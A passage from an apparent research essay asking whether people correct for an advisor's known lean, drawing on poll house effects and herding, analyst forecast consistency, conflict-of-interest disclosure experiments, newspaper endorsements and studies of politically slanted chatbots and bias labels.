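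Clinton and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the error, including late changes of mind and Trump supporters lying to interviewers. They suspected that the Republicans who answered polls differed from those who didn't, but even after the election result was known, they could not confirm this, because nobody knew how the people who refused to answer had voted.

The polls were more accurate in 2024. AAPOR (2025) found that the average miss on the lead, in either direction, fell from 5.3 points to 3.3 across all offices. But the polls overstated Democrats for the third presidential election in a row, this time by 2.7 points, and the error had begun to look like a lean that someone could subtract.

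AAPOR's figures for national presidential polls make it possible to test that idea. A plus sign in the table means that the polls overstated the Democrat's lead. The last column shows what would have happened if an aggregator had subtracted the error from four years earlier. (The figure for 2020 differs slightly from the earlier review's because AAPOR recounted the polls.)

| Election | Error in the polls | Error after subtracting the previous one |
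|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 | – |
| 2004 | +1.4 | +4.7 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | −1.2 |

From 2004 on, the correction would have raised the average miss from about 2.0 points to 2.8. It would have helped noticeably in 2020 and 2024, when the error repeated, and done the most harm in 2004 and 2016, when the error changed direction.

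In November 2026 the polls' lean changed direction again. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concludes that polls before the midterms got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. According to Morris's *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 in either direction since 1998. They did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. In the national House vote, polls had them ahead by about 9 points and they were on course to win by about 14. Subtracting the 2.7-point Democratic lean of 2024 would have raised the average miss from 3.5 points to about 6.

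In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, Rothschild (2026) suggests that pollsters may have caused part of the miss by correcting for earlier ones. Many firms tried to make up for missing Trump voters by weighting their samples on party or on how people said they had voted before, and nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024. Morris mostly blames a related step, firms' models of who will vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. He thinks the models that relied most on people's past voting were the furthest off. His evidence is strongest for his own polls, and he acknowledges that his test can't rule out every kind of missing voter.

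The final poll from the firm AtlasIntel had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, while Silver Bulletin's average had them ahead by 8.9. An aggregator who treated that gap as a house effect and subtracted all of it would have discarded about 5 points of correct information. Like firm B, AtlasIntel looked slanted because most of its competitors were wrong.

### What breaks the correction

Even a correction for differences between firms works only while each firm's house effect stays constant. Jackman contacted all five organisations to check that they hadn't changed their methods during the campaign. When a New Zealand firm began including an online sample, freerangestats.info's *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) had to let the firm's house effect change from that date. An aggregator can re-estimate the house effect after such a change, but will keep subtracting the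 old figure if they don't know about it.

A house effect can also grow without any announced change. Strength In Numbers estimated that one firm, InsiderAdvantage, overstated Trump's approval by about 3 points before mid-April 2025 and by 6 or 7 after. Morris could not rule out that some pro-Republican firms had altered their methods, but he thought it more likely that their methods were slow to pick up changes in opinion, so their results stayed the same as opinion moved. Similarly, a chatbot's lean could grow if new evidence about rent caps appeared and its answers stayed the same.

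A lean is also hard to measure when there are too few polls. AAPOR found that in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, 15 states had no public presidential polls and another 11 had only one or two, which left little to compare a firm's results with. FiftyPlusOne (2026), Morris's polling site, had a similar problem when it tried to adjust polls of all registered voters to match polls of likely voters. Few firms had polled likely voters early in the campaign, so its estimate of the gap between the two groups was unstable. Its published average then jumped on 1 June, although opinion hadn't shifted, because the site changed which group it treated as the standard.

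Herding, in which a firm adjusts its results towards the consensus, usually to avoid embarrassment, is harder to detect. Suppose nine honest firms each have a random error of 3 points, and their average has an error of 1. A tenth firm does no interviews and publishes the average of the other nine. Its error is also 1, so it looks three times as accurate as any honest firm, and its house effect is zero. But it has added no information. An honest tenth poll would have had an error of 3 points, but including it would have reduced the average's error from 1 to 0.95. If several firms herd, their agreement also makes the consensus look more certain than it is.

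Many people suspected herding in 2024 because polls in the swing states were unusually close together. The standard deviation of the leads within a state averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Random sampling alone should produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points in the leads from polls of 800 people. AAPOR tested for herding by comparing each poll with two averages of other polls, one from the seven days before its release and one from the seven days after. A firm that copied the consensus would be closer to the earlier polls, which it could see, than to the later ones, and only one firm showed this pattern.

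AAPOR attributed this to firms having adopted similar methods. Weighting samples to the same past vote makes their results more alike even if no firm copies another. This is more honest than herding, but it does some of the same harm, because firms that make the same assumptions will also be wrong together. AAPOR warned in 2025 that similar methods "can amplify shared blind spots", and if Morris is right about the turnout models, roughly that happened a year later.

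### Which of these conditions AI advice meets

Aggregators can correct polls as well as they do because a poll produces a number, many firms measure the same thing, the election later shows the true result, and a specialist does the arithmetic. The table compares polling with two questions the tenant might ask a chatbot.

| What the correction needs | Election polls | "How many flats will builders add under the cap?" | "Should tenants' security count for more than owners' rights?" |
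|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Yes, the lead in points | Yes, if she asks for one | No |
| Many sources | Yes, 86 firms in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign | Several chatbots | Several chatbots |
| A later true result | Within days or weeks | After years, and only for the policy the city chooses | Never |
| A specialist who corrects | Yes, the aggregators | No established one | No established one |

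Researchers can score how slanted an answer to the question about values seems by asking people to rate it, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. But a tenant who knows that a chatbot scores −0.17 can't use that number to correct the slant in four paragraphs about fairness.

The lack of a true result to check against matters most. Jackman calls election polling "somewhat unusual" in having such a visible benchmark, and most surveys have none. Presidential approval is a closer parallel to advice on values, since no election reveals the share of Americans who approved of Trump on a given day in June. Strength In Numbers can still say that one firm's approval figures run higher than another's, but it can't check whether every firm's figures are too high.

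The same would be true of a service that compared chatbots by asking each one the same questions every week and reporting how far its answers were from the average. If most chatbots lean the same way, the average leans too, and an even-handed chatbot would appear to lean the opposite way, as firm B did. Developers who wanted a score of zero would also have a reason to herd, by training their chatbots to answer like everyone else's.

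A reader of a polling average benefits from the correction without knowing what a house effect is. For a firm that polls often, the aggregator's k is close to 1, so a known lean easily passes the break-even test against an unknown one. The tenant using a chatbot would have to do the subtraction herself, with a label that probably doesn't give the size of the slant and perhaps only one answer to work from. The success of poll aggregation is therefore evidence that specialists can remove a measured lean from a series of numbers, but much weaker evidence that a disclosed slant would help her.

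Polling does suggest one way to use a slanted advisor without knowing its slant. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when people track changes in support, because it affects the earlier and later polls equally. The tenant could likewise ask one chatbot how many flats builders would add under a 3% cap on rent increases and under a 6% cap. If it underestimates both figures by 400, the difference is still right. She wouldn't need a label, a second chatbot or an election, but the chatbot would have to lean equally far in both answers.

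## Do users prize consistency over accuracy? What financial analysts show

Poll aggregators correct for a polling firm's lean on their readers' behalf. In the stock market, professional and amateur investors respond to the same slanted analysts, so researchers can compare how well each group corrects for the slant. These analysts work at brokerage firms, where they forecast companies' earnings per share and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell their stock. Companies announce actual earnings every quarter, which shows how far off each forecast was and in which direction.

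### An analyst who is always three cents low

In *Analyst Forecasts*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Gilles Hilary, an accounting researcher at the business school INSEAD, compares two analysts. Analyst A's forecasts are always three cents below what the company earns. Analyst B's are sometimes two cents too high and sometimes one cent too low. Hilary says investors should prefer A.

Suppose the company is about to earn 100 cents a share, and B errs in each direction half the time.

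| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 97 cents | 102 or 99 cents |
| Average size of the error at face value | 3 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Average size of the error once an investor removes the average lean | 0 | 1.5 cents |

Taken at face value, B's forecasts are twice as accurate as A's. But an investor who knows A's record can add three cents and get the exact earnings. She can't do this with B, because a forecast of 102 could mean earnings of 100 or 103. By the break-even rule, she does better with A once she corrects for more than half of the three cents.

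When investors know a forecaster's slant, a forecast that looks like bad news can be good news. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) gives an example in which investors expect a company to earn 50 cents a share and its manager forecasts 48. If they know the manager's forecasts are always three cents too low, they should raise their estimate to 51.

### What moves share prices

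Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, tested whether real investors reason like this. They used quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006, covering 38,096 pairings of an analyst with a company. For each pairing, they measured consistency by the standard deviation of the analyst's errors, keeping the plus and minus signs. A constant lean doesn't count against an analyst on this measure, so Analyst A would have a standard deviation of zero. They then ranked the analysts who followed the same company by consistency, and separately by accuracy, which they measured by the size of the errors regardless of direction.

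They measured an analyst's influence by how far the share price moved in the three days around each new forecast, relative to the gap between that forecast and the average of the previous three.

Consistent analysts moved prices more. An increase of one standard deviation in the consistency ranking was associated with a price reaction stronger by 47% of the median, compared with about 11% for the same increase in the accuracy ranking. The effect of consistency was 4.4 times that of accuracy, but only 1.6 times when Hilary and Hsu gave extreme reactions less weight. Together, the two rankings and several other analyst characteristics explained less than 2% of the differences in influence.

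Investors seem to have learned from analysts' records. Price reactions to an analyst's first six forecasts were unrelated to how consistent the next six were. If consistent analysts were influential only because they had good contacts from the start, their early forecasts should have moved prices more too. Consistency also mattered more among analysts with large errors, and accuracy among those with small ones. Hilary and Hsu suggest that investors more easily notice and correct for a large slant. Users might therefore fail to correct for a mild slant in a chatbot.

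A stronger price reaction shows that investors gave a forecast more weight, but it doesn't directly show that they added the three cents back, and it doesn't mean they liked the lean. An analyst with equally steady errors and no lean would be at least as useful, as a steady neutral advisor was in the rent-cap example.

Consistency also helped analysts' careers. The most consistent analysts were roughly 3 percentage points less likely than the least consistent to move from a large brokerage to a small one in the following year. Accuracy made almost no difference to this once Hilary and Hsu controlled for consistency, and neither quality had a detectable effect on promotions. Consistency raised an analyst's chance of making the "All Star" list, which *Institutional Investor* magazine compiles from fund managers' votes, by about 15 points. Accuracy raised it by about 13, so the fund managers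 who voted valued the two about equally.

Hilary and colleagues found a similar pattern in 6,813 quarterly forecasts that companies issued between 2002 and 2010. They counted a chief executive as consistent if the company's forecast errors had varied less than those of the analysts' average forecast over the previous two years. After they removed each executive's average lean, the correlation between the news in a forecast and the movement in the share price was 0.31 for consistent executives and 0.17 for the others. It was 0.31 for accurate executives and 0.28 for inaccurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts also revised their own forecasts more closely in line with those of consistent executives.

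### Who benefits from consistency

Both studies also compared companies by how much of their stock belonged to institutional investors, such as pension funds, which employ people to study forecasts. The table shows how strongly consistency and accuracy increased the price reaction to a forecast. The studies use different units, so the numbers are comparable only within each study.

| | More institutional ownership | Less institutional ownership |
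|---|---|---|
| Analysts: effect of consistency | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Analysts: effect of accuracy | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Executives: effect of consistency | 5.04 | −0.21 |
| Executives: effect of accuracy | −0.81 | 8.82 |

The two negative figures are indistinguishable from zero. Where institutions held less of the stock, investors responded to executives' accuracy but not their consistency. This makes sense for people who take forecasts at face value, because they are better off with Analyst B.

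Portokalis (2013), writing for investment professionals in *Analyst Forecast Consistency (Digest Summary)*, warns that small investors may not benefit from consistent but biased forecasts. Hilary advises them to read an analyst's whole report and consider the analyst's incentives. Few people will do that, just as few will investigate how a chatbot was trained when they ask it about a ballot measure.

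### Bias on purpose

The lean in these forecasts is partly deliberate. Companies like to announce earnings that beat expectations, so managers give better access to information to analysts who set an easy target. Those analysts can then estimate earnings more precisely, and they publish a figure a few cents below their estimate. Their errors are steadier because of the better information, not because they subtract a few cents.

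Hilary and Hsu found that analysts who most often forecast too low were more consistent but less accurate, and that the loss in accuracy was about half as large as the gain in consistency. Analysts also forecast too low more often when institutions owned more of the stock, presumably because those investors could correct for the bias. Hilary and colleagues suggest that executives who are good at being consistent might also exaggerate the bias in their own forecasts so that investors notice it. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, found signs that companies rely less on accounting adjustments to beat forecasts when analysts' bias already helps them do so.

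In October 2000, American regulators began requiring companies to give important information to all investors at the same time. Analysts then lowered their forecasts less, but their errors became larger and less consistent. Hilary told INSEAD Knowledge that regulation had reduced bias but made forecasts less informative. A comparison of the years before and after can't rule out other causes, although he and Hsu allowed for a long-term trend.

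A chatbot doesn't depend on executives for information, so it has no reason to make this trade. But rewarding chatbots for predictability could have a worse result. An analyst can't become consistent by forecasting 97 cents every quarter, because the errors would vary as much as the company's earnings. Advice about values can't be measured against a result like earnings, so a chatbot that always said "vote no" to rent caps would get a perfect score for consistency.

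### Small investors took the advice literally

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, compared how large and small traders respond to analysts' stock recommendations. They paid special attention to analysts whose bank had recently underwritten the company's shares, meaning it had helped sell them to investors. These analysts have an extra reason to be positive because their bank wants more of the company's business.

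The 2004 working version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, reports that fewer than 5% of recommendations were to sell. Analysts tied to an underwriter recommended "buy" or "strong buy" 72% of the time, against 57% for other analysts. An investor who knew this would treat "buy" as closer to "hold".

Malmendier and Shanthikumar matched 86,962 recommendations from February 1994 to July 2001 with trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They treated trades below $20,000 as those of individuals and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions, and left out those in between. They then compared the number of trades initiated by buyers with the number initiated by sellers over a two-day period. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far this balance departed from what was normal for the stock that year. Positive numbers mean more buying than usual.

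| Recommendation | Large traders, analyst without a tie | Large traders, analyst with a tie | Small traders, analyst without a tie | Small traders, analyst with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Buy | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Hold | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Large traders in effect treated every recommendation as one step lower than stated. They bought on "strong buy", did nothing on "buy" and sold on "hold". When the analyst had a tie to the underwriter, large traders didn't buy even on "strong buy". Small traders followed recommendations as written, whoever made them.

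Taking the advice literally lowered returns. Among companies that had recently issued shares, a portfolio that exactly followed the recommendations of analysts with ties returned 11.5% over a year, compared with 13.8% for one that followed other analysts and 15.8% for one that bought every such company's shares when it issued them.

Small traders may not have known which analysts had underwriting ties, since finding out took some effort and the recommendations weren't prominently labeled. But this doesn't explain why they ignored the general bias, which anyone could have noticed from how rarely analysts said "sell". They also didn't respond more to analysts at firms that never underwrote shares, whose independence was easy to check.

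These figures give a rough estimate of the correction share, k. When the analyst had a tie, large traders reduced their response to a "strong buy" by 0.13 and small traders by 0.02. If the large traders' adjustment was about right, small traders made less than a fifth of the needed correction on "strong buy" and none on "buy". Both estimates for small traders are imprecise and can't be distinguished from zero.

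Small traders eventually changed their behaviour. In 2001, the press began to report heavily on lawsuits over analysts' conflicts of interest. The working version's figures for May to December 2002 show that small traders no longer bought on "buy" or "strong buy" and sold on "hold". Falling share prices may explain some of this change. Still, the change suggests that the public can learn to discount slanted advice after a scandal, though a brief disclosure in small print may not have the same effect. Experiments on conflict-of-interest disclosure test the effect of disclosure more directly.

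### Different advice for different audiences

Analysts seem to know that small and large traders use their reports differently. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that small traders act on recommendations but mostly ignore whether a new earnings forecast is higher or lower than the last one, while large traders respond to the forecasts. An analyst who wants to encourage buying without losing large traders' respect therefore does best to exaggerate the recommendation but not the forecast.

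More than half of all analysts at some point gave an unusually positive recommendation and a less positive forecast for the same stock. Genuine optimism should raise both. Analysts who had shown this mismatch for a particular stock had a 62% probability of showing it the next time, compared with 49% for those who hadn't.

A chatbot's slant could differ in the same way without anybody planning it. The chatbot might give a sound forecast of how many flats builders will add under a rent cap, but lean heavily towards one side when advising people how to vote. Forecasts are much easier to score than voting advice, so a published measure of slant might cover only the forecasts. A tenant who relied on that measure would correct too little for the slant in the voting advice.

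### Software that does the subtracting

Investors can now use a statistical model to estimate an analyst's lean instead of doing it by hand. The model learns from thousands of past forecasts how errors relate to factors such as the company's size, its recent results and the analyst's earlier mistakes. When a new forecast comes out, the model predicts its error, and the investor adjusts the forecast by that amount.

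The simplest version uses only the analyst's average past error for the company. In Hilary and Hsu's data, this explained 19% of the variation in forecast errors, and adding the previous quarter's error raised the figure to 20%. Both figures overstate how well the method works, because Hilary and Hsu calculated the averages from the same errors they were trying to explain. These simple models therefore leave most of the variation in analysts' errors unexplained.

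Machine learning seemed to do much better. In *Man vs. Machine Learning*, Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) compared analysts' forecasts with those of a model designed to be unbiased, and found that analysts were too optimistic on average, especially about the distant future. (Analysts can be too optimistic a year ahead and still forecast a few cents too low just before the announcement.) A trading strategy based on the predicted errors appeared to earn 1.54% a month more than its risk would justify, or about 20% a year.

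Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced that profit to look-ahead bias, meaning the model had used information investors didn't have at the time. Once they removed the bias, the extra profit vanished. Simpler linear models forecast earnings just as accurately, and trading on their forecasts worked better.

One explanation is that professional investors had already corrected for the errors, so prices left little to gain. This would fit the evidence that large traders discount biased recommendations, and earlier research cited by Hilary and colleagues showing that the market filters out much of the predictable bias in executives' forecasts. But a model that predicted errors badly would earn nothing either, so the lack of profit doesn't prove that investors had corrected for the errors.

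Correcting a bias can also achieve little even when nobody has corrected it before. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examines online markets where people bet on whether someone will achieve a personal goal, and finds that the prices are systematically too high. A correction learned from past markets improved the forecasts one day after a market opened, but only by 2.5% on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened. By the time the markets closed, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. The main problem was that the prices didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail, and adjusting the prices can't supply that information.

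### What this means for users of AI advice

For investors with data, staff and money at stake, k is probably close to 1, at least when the lean is large and steady. For the public, k was close to zero in the 1990s, when the lean was easy to discover but nobody pointed it out to them. A clear label might raise the public's k, but probably not to the professionals' level.

The gap matters more for voting than for investing. Professional trading moves share prices, so a small investor who has never heard of low forecasts still buys at a price that partly corrects for them. Expert voters don't protect others in this way, because their votes count the same as anyone else's. If 5% of voters removed all of a chatbot's slant and the rest removed 20%, the average k would be only 0.24, and a slant of 5 points would still leave an average error of 3.8 points.

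Software could in principle raise k for everybody. If a chatbot's forecasts of new building had been 300 flats too low on average, a browser extension could add 300 to the next one, and the tenant wouldn't need to read a label or do arithmetic. As with polls, this would work only if there were true results to check against and the slant didn't change.

Advice about values contains no number to adjust, but a second AI model could rewrite the answer or add arguments the answer left out. That model would also be an advisor with its own slant, though. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) studies a version of this problem in finance, namely how biases in training data affect the predictions of earnings models.

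If such software worked well, the developer could run it before the tenant saw the answer, which would make the chatbot close to neutral. Separate software would still help people who didn't trust the developer to make the correction, or who wanted to compare the slanted and corrected answers.

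## Do people correct for an advisor's lean once they know it?

Small investors in the 1990s took slanted recommendations literally, but nobody had pointed the slant out to them. In experiments, researchers can tell some people, but not others, about an advisor's bias and compare what the two groups do. Most of these experiments involve conflicts of interest, where the advisor gains if the listener makes a particular choice. A listener who knows about a conflict can tell which way the advice probably errs, but not how far. The same is true for a user who is told that a chatbot "leans towards markets".

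### Jars of coins

The best-known experiment is in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), with details in Cain's dissertation of the same name. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students took the role of estimator or advisor. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10 and $27, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisors examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a written suggestion.

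Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisors also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more, up to $5.50, when it was too high. Half of the estimators whose advisors gained from high guesses saw a note in large bold type explaining how the advisor earned money.

| | Shared interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
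| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Inflation in the suggestion | – | $3.68 | $7.68 |
| Inflation left in the guess | – | $2.60 | $3.93 |
| Share the estimator removed | – | 29% | 49% |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Inflation here means the increase over the group with shared interests. Disclosure led estimators to remove more of the inflation, though this change could be due to chance. It also led advisors to inflate their suggestions about twice as much, so estimators' guesses ended up more inflated than if they hadn't known about the conflict. The drop in earnings was on the border of statistical significance.

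Cain and his co-authors give two reasons why advisors exaggerated more. Some expected estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes later experiments in which people did judge biased advice as less unethical when a disclosure came first. But some advisors became more restrained after disclosure because they feared estimators would dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

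The jars were a flawed test because the students tended to underestimate how much money they held. The average jar held $18.16, and estimators who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right overall, though their individual guesses missed by $6.69 on average. Cain and his colleagues so ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Without disclosure, advisors inflated prices by about $32,000 and estimators removed 41% of this. With disclosure, the figures were about $51,000 and 49%, and estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

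Disclosure made the human advisors exaggerate more, but it may not have that effect on a chatbot. A chatbot's slant comes from its training and instructions, so adding a notice won't increase it unless the developer also changes the model. If the coin advisors had kept their inflation at $3.68 and estimators had still removed 49%, only $1.88 would have remained, compared with $2.60 without disclosure. The $1.88 figure is probably too low, since estimators may have discounted more partly because the suggestions were more obviously inflated. Still, these experiments are stronger evidence against disclosure by people than against disclosure by chatbots.

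### Warnings that fail or backfire

Sometimes people don't correct at all. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them one way or the other. The suggestions pulled answers strongly in their direction, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

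Experts can fail to correct too. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, showing authors' financial ties to only some of the reviewers. When authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration rated the manuscripts 2.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 among those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, and correcting for bias would have lowered the ratings, not raised them. Yet the reviewers believed they could correct for conflicts they knew about. A declared conflict doesn't prove that a paper is biased, so some reviewers may have been right to leave their ratings alone.

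Disclosure can make people follow bad advice more often. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews experiments in which people chose between two dice lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisors would win a prize only if the chooser picked the worse lottery, and most of them recommended it. 52% of choosers followed this advice when the advisor's interest was hidden, and 81% did when it was disclosed, although they said they trusted the advice less after disclosure. Rejecting the advice would have denied the advisor a prize and implied that the advisor was biased.

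This kind of pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, since it earns no prize and few users would worry about offending it. The pressure also depends on who makes the disclosure. In another of these experiments, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict personally, but only 52% did when they learned of it from someone else. Letting choosers revise their decision after the advisor had left reduced the share who followed the bad advice from 88% to 50%.

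A disclosure can also make an advisor seem more knowledgeable. Sah and her colleagues showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon, who told them they had prostate cancer and described surgery and radiation. In one version, the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery because he knew more about it. The share who chose surgery rose from 65% to 74%, apparently because the admission increased their trust in his expertise. The tenant could easily take "leans towards markets" to mean that a chatbot knows a lot about economics.

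### When disclosure helps

Thinking about a disclosure seems to reduce this effect. When Sah and her colleagues asked readers of a sponsored blog post to write down their thoughts about the sponsorship notice, the post became less persuasive. But it was often still at least as persuasive as it was without the notice. Sah recommends having a third party give people a clear disclosure before the advice, and letting them decide in private.

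Even a disclosure that meets most of these conditions may not change much. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, sent patients a letter before their appointments if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, 57% of those sent the letter knew of the ties when surveyed. There was no detectable difference in trust in the doctor or missed appointments between these patients and those sent an ordinary letter. Patients may have been reluctant to doubt their doctor because finding another one takes effort, much more than switching chatbots does.

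Disclosure works better when people can compare the biased advice with other advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice nearly at face value, even with a disclosure. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if the disclosures identified both sources correctly, the biased advice was clearly biased, and people saw both pieces of advice at once. A side-by-side display of chatbot answers could let people see both at once, but a mild slant wouldn't be clear enough to meet the second condition.

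Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, make a related criticism of more optimistic experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. Most slanted advice is less blatant, and an advisor can be biased without knowing it.

Disclosure can also improve the advice itself. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports experiments with real advisors in which disclosure reduced bias where people expected advisors to put clients first, and increased it where they expected advisors to look after themselves. A chatbot has no sense of professional duty for disclosure to prompt, but its developer might. Having to publish a slant could push a company to reduce it, or make the company feel that users had been warned and were now responsible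 for themselves.

### Readers who know their newspaper

Newspaper readers seem to correct much better. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) used daily surveys to compare how a newspaper's readers planned to vote before and after it endorsed a candidate in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. This helps separate the effect of the endorsement from readers' tendency to choose newspapers they already agree with.

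In the 2008 working version, Knight and Chiang estimate how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, given its owner and its readers' politics. For 2000, they put the probability at 90% for the *New York Times*, 54% for the *Washington Post* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*. As expected, the *Times* endorsed Al Gore and the *Morning News* endorsed George W. Bush, and each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. Surprising endorsements from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* persuaded about 3% of their readers.

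Their model shows what full correction means when the advice is just a name. If a newspaper endorses the Democrat with probability q, a rational reader's opinion of the candidates should move by an amount proportional to:

φ/q towards the Democrat after a Democratic endorsement

φ/(1 − q) towards the Republican after a Republican endorsement

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at the newspaper's threshold for endorsing a Democrat. For the *Times*, q is 0.9 and φ is about 0.175, so endorsing the Democrat moves readers by 0.19, and endorsing the Republican would move them the other way by 1.75, nine times as much. But the *Times* is nine times as likely to endorse the Democrat, so the two effects cancel on average, and its slant gives it no systematic power over readers who know about it. This result extends Calvert's argument about surprising advice to a whole readership.

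Knight and Chiang then tested whether endorsements also had an effect that didn't depend on how predictable they were, as they would if readers ignored slant. They found no such effect, which suggests that k was close to 1, but the estimate is imprecise. The main result was only borderline significant when they allowed a separate trend for each newspaper's readers, and it was not significant when they measured the politics of the whole local market instead of the newspaper's readers.

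These readers also had an easy task, because many had probably known their newspaper's politics for years and an endorsement is a single, clearly marked recommendation. Slant in everyday coverage may be harder to correct for. Knight and Chiang cite an estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. Chatbots seldom endorse candidates, so their slant is more like the slant in news coverage.

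### When nobody discloses the chatbot's lean

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how an unlabeled, slanted chatbot affects users. They had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased until the study was over.

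Participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, before and after asking a conservative, liberal or neutral chatbot about them. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift towards the conservative side were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for those who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds of such a shift with the conservative chatbot were about four times as high as with the neutral one, for both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot made no detectable difference on the liberal topics, because the neutral one had already moved people to the left.

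In another task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, got the chatbot's comments and made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved about the same amount in the opposite direction. The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different goals, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society.

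Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between them and the people who hadn't noticed. This is weaker evidence than a test of disclosure, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed, and the groups were small. Some people may also have noticed only at the end of the conversation, or when they reached the survey question. But the finding fits the results on anchoring, where knowing that a suggestion was manipulative didn't stop it from working.

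Knowledge of AI may help people resist an advisor's lean a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less on the conservative topics. In the budget task, Fisher and colleagues found only borderline differences, for one spending area in each party. People rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may have differed in other ways, so these results don't show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

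### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a label. The study surveyed 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

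Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Among the rest, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data had a liberal lean, and Democrats read that it had a conservative one. Half of this last group also read about political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

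| What participants read | Average fall in agreement with the false belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the material on Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had no detectable effect. People reacted only when the message gave the direction of the advisor's lean. This matters for disclosure because many chatbots carry a similarly general notice that they can make mistakes.

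But their reaction made them less accurate. ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most experts hold, and 34% of participants who read no warning gave up the false belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. People can therefore discount an advisor without being well calibrated. A participant who knew nothing about economics could reasonably have become more cautious after the warning, but she still ended up further from the evidence.

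People also discounted advice that went against the supposed lean. A Republican who supports rent control and has been told that ChatGPT leans left should find its argument against rent control more convincing. Yet the warning reduced persuasion even among people whose false belief ran against their own party's usual position. They seem to have treated the label as a reason to resist the chatbot in general, rather than to adjust for a particular slant. After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more in their conversations, which supports this reading. They were also less willing to let AI challenge their views again.

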